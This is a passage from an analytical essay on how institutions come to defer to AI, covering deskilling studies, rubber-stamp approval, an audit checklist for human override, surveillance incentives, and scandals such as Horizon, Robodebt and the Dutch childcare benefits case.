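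Most of the recent studies are of programming, and their subjects are closer to people at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, then take a quiz. Those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the rest averaged 67 percent, and the gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), engineers who used the AI to ask about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. Using AI didn't save a statistically significant amount of time.

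Participants in two later studies got more done with AI but understood less of what they had produced. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on a coding task, and students without it scored 69 percent. When asked about their code straight afterwards, the students with ChatGPT recalled 41 percent and the others 53 percent. About a quarter of those with ChatGPT couldn't recall a single line they had submitted. The students with ChatGPT also spent only about half as long on one of the tasks, which may largely explain why they recalled less.

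In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. One group had a *coding agent*, an AI that edits the program itself. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Students with the agent worked faster and more accurately but understood their programs less well. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it still did slightly better, because they started from a program that worked better. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

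With the agent, beginners also produced programs as accurate as those of more skilled students, although the beginners understood their programs less. Similarly, the housing office's manager would no longer be able to tell from the finished work which of her caseworkers could do it alone. The students reported understanding less with the agent but preferred it anyway.

Not every experiment finds harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance while they had it and had no detectable effect afterwards. In medicine, whether AI weakens skills is largely unsettled. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that trainees detect more adenomas while using AI. It names how well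 they do without AI after training as the priority for future research. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did slightly better after giving up AI than before they got it, but they had also gained about 17 months of experience, and the improvement disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the patients' age.

People may be learning other skills instead. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and describe a growing kind of work that consists of directing, evaluating and correcting AI. This work takes real skill, but engineers who learned to program before AI draw on what they already knew, and it isn't obvious that someone could learn to correct programs without ever having learned to write them.

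### Whether the loss matters if AI is always available

People have lost skills to machines before without much regret. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites research linking GPS to weaker navigation and spell-checkers to weaker spelling, yet few people would give up either tool. Some of the skills people lose to AI won't be missed either. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* mentions doctors' paperwork, billing and scheduling. A doctor who no longer has to fill in insurance forms may forget how, but has more time for patients.

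Even losing a valuable skill can be a good bargain. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without. Suppose that using AI also cost them six percentage points whenever it was off, as the Polish study suggests at worst, so that they found adenomas in only 30.7 percent of unassisted procedures. A hospital would still find more adenomas overall than it did before AI, provided the AI was on for at least 43 percent of procedures:

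0.43 × 44.7 + 0.57 × 30.7 ≈ 36.7

With AI on almost all the time, the lost skill would hardly show in the hospital's results. Most patients would presumably take that bargain.

The calculation assumes that doctors whose unaided skill has declined do as well with AI as doctors whose skill hasn't. That is plausible for software that finds every growth by itself, but less so for software that only marks what the doctor has already brought into view. The disappointing 25.3 percent that Polish doctors achieved *with* AI is a reason to check. An average also obscures the fact that failures happen all at once. If the software is down for three days a year, every doctor and patient loses it on the same three days. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, warned in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions that a cyber-attack could leave doctors without AI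 and performing worse than before they had it.

People also need skills to judge the AI while it is working. Anthropic, which sells one of the most widely used coding assistants, said it ran Shen and Tamkin's trial partly because humans would still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. The engineers who had learned with AI were especially bad at finding errors. In routine cases, human checking probably does lose its value as AI improves, since a doctor who overrules a better diagnostician mostly makes things worse. But the record that justifies trusting the AI has to come from somebody who can tell when it is wrong, and a second AI is a doubtful substitute if both make the same mistakes.

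A country could probably let most of its caseworkers forget how to assess a claim, so long as it kept enough people who could audit the software and train others. For the deference path, then, average skill matters less than whether a profession still has those people. This makes never-skilling, where people never learn a skill, more dangerous here than deskilling, where they lose one they had. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes deskilling as the most visible kind of loss and in principle the simplest to reverse, because people who once had a skill can practise it again. People who never had it need teachers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, warns that companies that stop hiring junior programmers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years, and the senior ones are the people who can tell whether the AI's programs are any good.

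## Checking whether institutions have handed over decisions and can take them back

A housing office can lose every caseworker who knew how to assess a claim and still have a caseworker's name on every decision. So to find out whether an institution has handed its decisions to AI, an assessor has to look at how people reach the decisions they sign. The assessor has to check separately whether the institution could take those decisions back, which depends mostly on staff, contracts and backlogs.

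### How approval becomes a formality

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows much less than her subordinate will often approve whatever he proposes, because finding out whether he is wrong would take too long. They were writing about people, but an AI that prepares decisions can gain real authority in the same way.

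Suppose a city wants a company to supply its school meals, and 60 companies bid. An AI rejects 52 bids that seem incomplete or too expensive, ranks the other eight, summarises each in a paragraph, and puts a tick next to the first. An official reads the summaries and clicks "approve", and the city records her as the person who chose the supplier. She could have picked any of the eight, but she never saw the other 52, one of which may only have lacked a certificate that the city already had on file. She also knows the winner's weaknesses only if they are in the summary.

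In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the business executive Tony Bader recommends that companies record what the AI filtered, ranked, summarised or set as the default, and who approved the result. These records would help an assessor see how much of the choice was left to the official. The official has far more control if she sets the filter herself and regularly reads a few rejected bids than if she uses the supplier's settings.

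Workload can take away much of the influence that remains. Suppose the housing office gives each caseworker 200 cases in a seven-hour day. That leaves just over two minutes for each case if she never takes a break. If it takes 20 minutes to read a file properly, one day's files would take her nine and a half days. She could read 11 files properly and spend a minute on each of the others, if a minute is enough to tell her which 11 to choose.

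Her manager then asks for a written reason whenever someone rejects a recommendation. If the reason takes 15 minutes to write, each rejection uses up the time for seven other cases at 126 seconds each, while agreeing takes no extra time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring a reason for agreement too. This would remove the imbalance, but with so little time per case, most people would presumably paste in the same sentence every time.

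Experienced caseworkers notice the most errors, so they spend the most time explaining in writing why they disagree with the software, which gives them more reason to leave. Their replacements object less, and the manager can soon report that staff and software almost always agree. No one ever decided to hand over the decisions.

### A checklist for an assessor

An institution may cite its *override rate*, the share of AI recommendations that its staff reject, as evidence that it is in control. A low rate proves nothing on its own, because staff who reject 1 percent of recommendations may have caught every error or picked files at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate isn't necessarily better, and so recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the statistics.

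The override rate is much more useful once an independent audit has measured how often the AI is wrong. If the audit finds errors in 5 percent of recommendations and staff reject only 1 percent, they catch at most a fifth of the errors.

| What to find out | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | It rises when an update makes the AI worse | It stays the same however often the AI is wrong |
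| Time per case | Long enough to read the file, and longer for hard cases | Two minutes for every case |
| Outcomes of overrides | Later checks mostly favour the official | Later checks mostly favour the AI, or nobody checks |
| Who can explain a decision | An official can say what settled it and what would have changed it | Staff repeat the AI's summary or refer the question to the supplier |
| A month without the system | The office has tried it and dealt with urgent cases on time | Nobody has tried it, or work stopped |

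Checking only the cases where staff overrode the AI misses the errors they accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends also auditing a sample of cases where staff agreed with the AI. An assessor could ask an experienced official to redo 200 of these cases without seeing the AI's answers.

An assessor can also ask who is able to stop the system and when they last did so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hiring example in which staff who handle applications can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant themselves, while those who monitor the whole system can switch the evaluation off. If nobody has ever used either power, the assessor should ask for a demonstration.

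Switching the system off for a month is the most demanding test. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes letting engineers pause the software that runs a city's buildings, power or transport for four hours. A municipal controller could pause it for 72 hours, and a civic board for 30 days. The board's power would be of little use in a city that couldn't manage for 30 days without the software. European law requires that a human be able to override high-risk AI systems, but according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), only contracts are likely to determine whether there is a real human fallback until late 2027.

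The month-long test creates a large backlog. Suppose the housing office receives 1,000 claims a week and its staff can decide only 600 without the AI. After four weeks, 1,600 claims are waiting. If the office can handle 1,100 a week once the AI is back, it needs another 16 weeks to clear them. Testing one team at a time would create a smaller backlog and still show whether anyone there could do the work.

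### Governments: a minister and a sounding board

In 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a member of his cabinet. According to the Tirana Times, he presented it as the overseer of all public procurement contracts and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The president's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made him directly responsible for Diella, so a human holds the legal power. If Diella had taken over the procurement decisions, this would be one of the clearest handoffs anywhere.

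Diella also doesn't seem to be awarding contracts yet. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported in August 2026 that Diella would "eventually" help evaluate tenders, and that the government hadn't fully explained how. In November, Rama said that work was ready to start on a new electronic system and that humans would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of the procurement reform. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that Diella itself presented the reform in a video message.

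So far the transfer is mostly symbolic, but it may become real. In the same speech, Rama said Diella would supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits, and the examination and evaluation of bids. Those steps determine which bids an official takes seriously, so the official could keep the final signature and still have very little influence. It would also matter a great deal who controlled Diella, because software that can't take a bribe can still be misused by someone who can change its settings. Prosecutors are investigating senior officials at the agency that built Diella over allegations that they rigged other tenders.

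Rama could probably drop Diella today without much disruption, but his successors might find it harder. Rama wants Diella to keep a file on every company, using data from more than 40 public registers, so that businesses can stop collecting documents for each bid. A government that wanted to remove Diella after several years would first have to set up another way of getting that information.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew criticism in August 2025 after saying in an interview that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a second opinion. Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, quotes the questions he had in mind: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Critics replied that Swedes hadn't elected ChatGPT. By his own account, Kristersson was consulting the chatbots and hadn't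 delegated anything to them. But a second opinion requires a first, and the interview doesn't establish whether he forms his own view before he asks.

Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, can stop using chatbots whenever he likes, and other people can remove him. His coalition lost its majority in the September 2026 election, and parliament confirmed him for a second term only after weeks of negotiation (Cole, 2026, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*). Because he is this easy to replace, the institution around him is still in control even if a chatbot influences him.

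Another Swedish example in Min's article may be more relevant to the deference path. A member of parliament, Olle Thorell, used ChatGPT to write 180 questions to ministers, whose staff had to answer within a set time. Critics said he was overburdening them. If more politicians did this, ministries would have a good reason to let AI draft the answers, even if nobody there particularly trusted it.

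### Companies: from doing the work to supervising it

Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study, covered more than 20 companies in which employees moved towards supervising AI. The companies were in health care and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and a group made up of finance, insurance and real estate. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, at companies ranging from those just trying out AI to those expanding uses that had worked. EconoTimes reports that the researchers found no consistent change in the skills the jobs required.

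The employees mainly handed over the running of a process. Their employers could presumably still reverse most of this, since these were early experiments. But "supervisor" could describe someone who investigates every odd result or someone who clicks "approve" 200 times a day. The same EconoTimes article cites Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its actions. An employer could easily make this worse by adding more approval requests to improve safety.

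I would want to see the checklist applied to companies like these before concluding that their employees had lost or kept control.

### Armed forces: the pressure to keep up

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) applies the gradual disempowerment argument to war. Countries compete to make their militaries faster, more efficient and more lethal. Military leaders will conclude that they should replace human operators with AI that is faster and possibly cheaper, and refusing may look irresponsible once a rival has done so. As AI takes over more, operations become too complex for meaningful human oversight. In this account, the fear that a rival will be faster is enough to drive the change, even if neither side trusts the AI very much.

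This is an argument about incentives, not a documented case of an armed force losing control. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme that could develop in that direction. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to the second, where it collects, organises and analyses information so that commanders can decide faster. Commanders keep the authority to act, but AI helps determine the information they act on. The strategy also includes integrating nuclear command and communications into the wider system.

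Perhaps the most detailed public claim about rubber-stamping in war appeared in the Israeli magazine *+972* in April 2024. It cited intelligence officers who said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender marked as a suspected militant in Gaza before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the officers' account is right, they had formal authority over each strike but almost no time to use it. Their commanders could have required longer checks at any point, but that would have meant fewer strikes.

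The checklist works badly for the most dangerous military decisions, because an override rate requires many cases and a nuclear warning system should produce almost none. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles. Petrov later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five. His superiors could not have predicted from any ordinary week's statistics whether he would override the machine that night. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could allow that kind of disobedience, and whether anyone should build the system if it couldn't.

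A country that puts humans back in charge may have to accept slower forces than its rivals have. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that each country might insist that its *adversaries* keep human control, since fully autonomous forces could be more dangerous to everyone. This is a good idea in principle, but compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors under an earlier arms treaty could tell two outwardly identical Russian missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable instrument can show whether an officer in another country really thinks before she approves a target.

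### Why organisations may change too slowly

Institutions may change more slowly than this suggests, since even replacing a hospital's booking system can take a long time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but in need of serious reform. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but not beyond human control.

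Narayanan adds in a separate note that delegating tasks is different from automating a whole process. AI now writes almost all the code at many software companies, but they still need engineers for the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify. He expects this work to remain a bottleneck and considers that a good thing, because people can stay in control without checking every task if they oversee the process at enough points. He thinks AI that improves itself in a fully closed loop could upset this balance.

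Some of the figures support them. Bader cites data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) showing that 20.2 percent of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7 percent in 2023. About four firms in five still did not use it, and many of those that did had probably not rearranged anything important around it.

However, slow organisations may not prevent the third link, for two reasons. First, individuals can defer long before their institution changes. Kristersson didn't need a procurement process or a new law to ask ChatGPT for advice, and neither does a caseworker who pastes a file into a chatbot. Second, reform could remove the bottlenecks that keep people in control. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, whether drug testing can become faster so that patients benefit from AI's discoveries. Removing needless delays seems right, but from outside it can be hard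 to tell them from the steps at which somebody would have noticed a mistake.

Slow change gives people more time to notice a handover and object to it. But an organisation that took ten years to rebuild itself around AI may also need ten years to change back. Applied to the deference path, Kapoor and colleagues' argument suggests that the third link is less likely to happen soon, but it gives no reason to think the fifth is less likely once the third has happened.

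### What makes a handover hard to reverse

The most obvious obstacle is the loss of staff. Suppose the housing office that receives 1,000 claims a week, and can decide 600 by hand, permanently stops using AI. Its backlog grows by 400 claims a week. If new assessors need 18 months of training, about 31,000 people will be waiting by the time they start. A politician who promised to bring back human decisions would face an election while those people were still waiting.

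The work may also have changed. Once an office has redesigned its forms, deadlines and records to suit the AI, hiring more people won't restore the old process. Other offices may depend on getting results within minutes, so they would have to change too.

An agency's dependence on an AI supplier can begin with a low price. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce for $1 for a year. Min reports that public servants in a Pennsylvania pilot saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. If an agency with 1,000 employees working eight-hour days came to rely on a saving of that size, it would need about 200 more people to do the same work without the tool. The supplier could then raise the price to almost the cost of those 200 people before the agency would save money by leaving. A rival supplier would keep the price down, but an agency that switched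 would still depend on AI.

Laws can make it harder for officials to take decisions back from an AI if they set deadlines that only the AI can meet. If companies have a legal right to a licence decision within a day, officials who need a week will break the law every time. Withdrawing a system because it was flawed can also lead people to challenge its old decisions. An office that made 50,000 decisions a year for five years would have 250,000 that could be challenged, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to defend the system.

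Reversal is still possible. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the AI, so the reversal was only partial. It was also easy, because many people can learn to answer payment questions in a few weeks.

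The British Home Office went further and withdrew software it had used since 2015 to sort visa applications into red, amber and green by risk, partly on the basis of nationality. Officials made the final decisions, but the colour affected how closely they examined each application. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the software in court with the campaign group Foxglove. In August 2020, before the court ruled, the Home Office agreed to stop using it and to leave nationality out of the sorting while it designed a replacement.

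The software was simple by today's standards, and the conditions for dropping it were nearly ideal. Officials had kept deciding applications themselves, so they only had to change how they sorted them. The pandemic had also stopped most travel, so there were few applications to sort. If the software had been making the decisions for years and the Home Office had dropped it in a normal summer, thousands of travellers would have been waiting for officials who had never decided a visa application on their own.

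## Tracing the effects on surveillance and civil liberties

An office that can't work without its AI has good reasons to give it more data and defend its decisions, which is how deference is supposed to increase surveillance and weaken civil liberties. But governments and companies watched people long before AI, and cheap software would help them watch more even if nobody trusted it.

Deference to AI is the cause of a loss of liberty only if the loss would not happen in a country that used the same AI but carefully checked every result.

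### Better advice needs more personal data

Someone who asks a chatbot how much protein is in an egg reveals almost nothing. If she asks it to plan her meals, the plans will be better if she tells it her weight, her allergies and what her doctor said last week. If she wants to stop thinking about food and let it order the groceries, it also needs her calendar and her bank card.

AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) describes enthusiasts who have already connected AI agents to their medical records and bank accounts. It also describes wearable devices that record and summarise a user's whole day.

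Deference to AI contributes to surveillance. A person who only consults an AI can decide how much to reveal with each question, but once she lets it decide for her, she has to give it permanent access to her information because she is no longer there to supply missing facts. Institutions face the same choice, as in Albania's plan to let its AI system Diella draw on more than 40 public registers.

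Even if a company doesn't want to spy on anyone, others can try to obtain the data it stores. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. A lawsuit that didn't involve these users therefore determined how long OpenAI kept their requests for help with things like an essay or a rash.

Better advice doesn't have to mean more surveillance, though. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) discusses privacy-enhancing technologies, some of which would let an AI analyse encrypted data without decrypting it. If these became cheap and common, people could defer to an AI about their health without creating a file for others to read. At the moment, most people who want personal advice hand over their data.

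### AI removes the labour cost of watching

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people in a country of about 16 million and used well over 100,000 informants. Few governments could afford surveillance on that scale, and its cost has protected privacy about as well as the law has.

Suppose a city wants officers to watch all of its 10,000 street cameras at all times. If one officer can follow ten screens, the city needs 1,000 officers on duty at any moment. Each officer works 35 of the week's 168 hours, so the city has to employ 4,800. No city would do this, so officers look at the recordings only after somebody reports a crime.

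If software watched the cameras instead and alerted an officer when it detected something suspicious, 48 officers could check every alert, even if every camera produced a false one each week and each check took ten minutes. The city would have cut its staff by 99 percent without trusting the software at all. This kind of surveillance can therefore spread without deference to AI if a government wants it, and a government that checks every alert might find the surveillance easier to defend in public.

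Bullock and colleagues expect that as monitoring gets cheaper, governments will watch more of life and enforce existing rules more strictly, perhaps to the point of "perfect enforcement", where every minor offence brings a penalty. Many laws were written on the assumption that this wouldn't happen. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty, and police officers mostly ignore it. But when Tesla's driving software did the same, American regulators had it recalled in 2022. Most people would find it oppressive to live under that standard themselves. Bullock and colleagues also see one benefit, because strict enforcement would expose bad laws and put pressure on legislators to change them.

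Detection is also only the first step. In one reported case, a government system correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department then acted late and inconsistently because nobody had worked out a procedure for following up. A state can know a great deal about its citizens and still lack the staff to do much with it. If it solves that problem by letting the software issue penalties too, officials no longer check the software's findings, and this deference makes the surveillance more harmful.

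### How voluntary disclosure becomes compulsory

People can also end up under surveillance by each agreeing to it. Suppose an insurer that makes no profit covers five drivers whose expected yearly claims are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, 300. Then it offers a lower premium to anyone who installs a device that records how they drive.

The safest driver accepts the device because her premium falls from 300 to 100. The other four now cost the insurer 350 on average, so it raises their premium to 350. The device then becomes attractive to the driver with expected claims of 200, and so on.

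| Expected claims of the driver who discloses | Premium before disclosing | Premium after disclosing | New premium for those still silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 350 |
| 200 | 350 | 200 | 400 |
| 300 | 400 | 300 | 450 |
| 400 | 450 | 400 | 500 |

The last driver pays 500 whether he installs the device or not, because not disclosing already identifies him as the worst risk. The driver with claims of 300 had nothing to gain from disclosing at the start, when her premium equaled her claims. She disclosed only because two others had done so first. The five still pay 1,500 in total, so as a group they have given up their privacy and saved no money, unless the devices make them drive better.

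Economists call this *unravelling*, an idea that AI Frontiers traces to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. It depends on disclosure being a small burden. If each driver would pay 120 to avoid having a recorder in the car, the first driver still discloses to save 200, and the second to save 150. The third would save only 100, so she does not disclose, and the process stops with three drivers unrecorded. If each would pay only 40 to avoid the recorder, the process runs to the end.

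AI Frontiers reports that more than 21 million American drivers share data with insurers, for discounts of up to 40 percent. The United States has well over 200 million licensed drivers, so roughly nine in ten do not share data, and unravelling in car insurance is far from complete even after years of large discounts. China's Zhima Credit, an opt-in score that brings benefits such as faster loan approval, claims more than 700 million authenticated users. Unravelling is closer to complete for credit scores in the United States. No law requires anyone to have one, but it is hard to rent a flat or borrow money without it.

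Unravelling has not reached most of life because proving that one is a good tenant or a reliable employee takes effort, and the proof is often easy to fake. AI Frontiers argues that AI will remove both obstacles. An assistant that has handled someone's messages, work and bills for three years could write a character reference in seconds, and a landlord might believe it because the tenant couldn't have staged three years of behaviour.

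Unlike the insurer, who can compare driving data with actual crashes, this landlord has to take the AI's judgment of character on trust. If landlords kept records and found that tenants with glowing AI references paid the rent no more reliably than others, the references would become worthless and people could refuse to disclose without being penalized. If landlords never check, people will have to disclose their private lives for a judgment that may be unreliable. So disclosure in narrow areas like driving doesn't require deference to AI, but its spread to character in general probably does.

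AI Frontiers also argues that privacy law can't stop this, because people are free to disclose what they like. That seems too pessimistic, because a law can forbid recipients to use the information. The United States did this in 2008, when it barred health insurers and employers from basing decisions on genetic tests. A person with excellent genes can't get cheaper health insurance by sending in her results, so others don't look suspicious for keeping theirs private.

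### How trust in a system shifts the burden of proof

When a computer record and a person's word conflict, either could be wrong. An official who trusts the computer tends to conclude that the person made a mistake or is lying. He then asks her to prove otherwise, but the logs and source code belong to the organisation accusing her. If she can't explain the discrepancy, he takes that as further evidence against her.

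A computer system can be very accurate even if most of the people it flags are innocent. Suppose a company has 12,000 branches that balance their accounts every week, and its software is 99.99 percent accurate, creating a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 balances. The branches produce 624,000 balances a year, so about 62 managers will face a shortfall that doesn't exist. If 30 other managers steal money that year, the software will have caused about two out of three shortfalls. An investigator who blames the manager each time because the software rarely makes mistakes will be wrong in most of these cases.

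Three scandals show what this can do to people. All of them involved software much simpler than today's AI.

From 1999 the British Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. Parliament overturned convictions by statute in 2024. Sir Wyn Williams, who led the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the false shortfalls.

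Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, contested a claim of about £25,000 without a lawyer. A judge ruled in 2007 that because he had signed his accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He couldn't, and he went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. In criminal cases, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show until 1999 that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament then repealed that rule, and courts presumed that computers worked unless there was evidence to the contrary.

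Of the three scandals, Horizon is the clearest example of deference. Judges, juries and even some defence lawyers accepted Horizon's data over the word of people with clean records. But Williams also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes, while the Post Office continued to maintain that the data was always accurate. The courts deferred partly because the Post Office withheld what it knew from them.

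From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme automatically looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It divided each person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her tax record would show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported earning nothing. To clear herself, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old.

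Before Australia introduced Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand. At its peak, the system sent out about that many letters each week. The government unlawfully claimed around A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Deference was not the main cause of this. Officials chose the calculation that the software performed, and anyone who had worked irregular hours could see why it was wrong. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it didn't comply with the law. Ministers wanted the savings. Automation mattered because it let the government make hundreds of thousands of bad accusations without employing anyone to look at each one.

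In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters for more than a decade and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. A missing signature or an unpaid contribution could be enough. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

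From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which benefit applications its officials would examine, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International, the officials who reviewed the high scores got no explanation of them. An official who knows only that a family scored high will probably read its file with that in mind, so deference may well have made the reviews harsher. But the rule that a small mistake cost a family its whole benefit came from the tax authority's reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. That rule would still have ruined families if the authority had picked them by lottery. Human fraud teams also pursued whole groups of parents on thin evidence.

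In all three scandals, the institution gained when the accusation was true and lost little when it was false. Deference gave the institution an excuse that sounded objective, but it was decisive only in the Horizon cases, where the courts could have stopped the prosecutions by insisting on proof that the system worked.

### An arrest in 2025

Today's AI already plays a part in similar mistakes. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for a crime he hadn't committed. As *The New York Times* reported that August, detectives had run a blurry camera image through facial recognition software, which returned several possible matches, including him. They put his photograph in a line-up, and the victim picked it out. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and location data from his phone put him about 12 miles away. He spent more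 than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

The police department says a facial recognition match is only a lead and can't justify an arrest by itself. Here the detectives also had a witness who had identified him. But software that searches a huge collection of faces for the one most like the suspect's will tend to find a lookalike, and a witness shown a lookalike may well pick him. Her choice mostly repeated the software's match, though it felt like an independent check. The detectives also went ahead despite his height and weight, which were independent evidence against the match. This fits the definition of automation bias quite well, but one case is little evidence of how often it happens.

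Harm can follow even when people check an AI's output properly. In October 2025, software that scans school cameras for guns mistook a bag of crisps for a weapon at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Security staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't notice the cancellation and reported the alert. Armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old, even though nobody who looked at the image had deferred to the software.

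A subpostmaster with enough money and a court order might have found the bug in Horizon, but a neural network may have no bug to find and still produce a score that nobody can fully explain. This makes it harder for an accused person to disprove the system, which is a good reason for courts to put the burden of proof back on whoever relies on it. A legal right to human review helps only if the reviewer doesn't also presume that the system is right.

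### A balance that AI can tip either way

Bullock and colleagues place such cases in a larger argument about what keeps a society free. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the state has enough power to keep order, enforce contracts and protect rights, and citizens have enough power to stop it from doing whatever it likes. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that is too strong a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. They call a state that is too weak to protect people from each other an "absent Leviathan".

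The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power, and new technology can help either. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work made democracy more likely, because large numbers of workers in one place could organise and were hard to suppress. More recently, the internet helped crowds gather against governments during the Arab Spring.

They expect *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks, to affect the balance in both directions. A government could use it to monitor its citizens in real time and enforce every rule. But citizens and companies could use AI to hide money behind complicated structures, invent false identities, or create more activity than an agency can track.

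Deference to AI could make a state more despotic by replacing its human officials. Bullock and colleagues reason that if AGI is better, cheaper and faster than officials, agencies that want to govern well would practically have to hand most of their tasks to it. That might be fairer in some ways. American tax authorities have audited an unusually large share of the poor families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. A more capable AI could ignore these families' trivial errors and examine the complicated returns of the rich. But human officials also have their own loyalties and motives, and it is unclear whether an AI would have the same commitments. A clerk who thinks a new rule is cruel can apply it slowly or leak it to a newspaper. A country that automated the clerk's job would lose that protection, even if deferring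 to the AI was warranted at first because it really did the job better.

A weak state doesn't necessarily mean less surveillance. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay by Samuel Hammond published by the Foundation for American Innovation, imagines a future in which the American government can't keep up and private organisations take over its functions. Neighbourhoods pool their doorbell cameras and buy drones, and residents get an alert when a camera recognises the walk of a known burglar. Hammond compares this to an airport, where people accept scans and searches that they would resent on the street, though in theory they can always leave. Nobody in that future has to defer to an AI. People move into the monitored neighbourhoods because public services elsewhere have become worse. Hammond offers these predictions as informed speculation.

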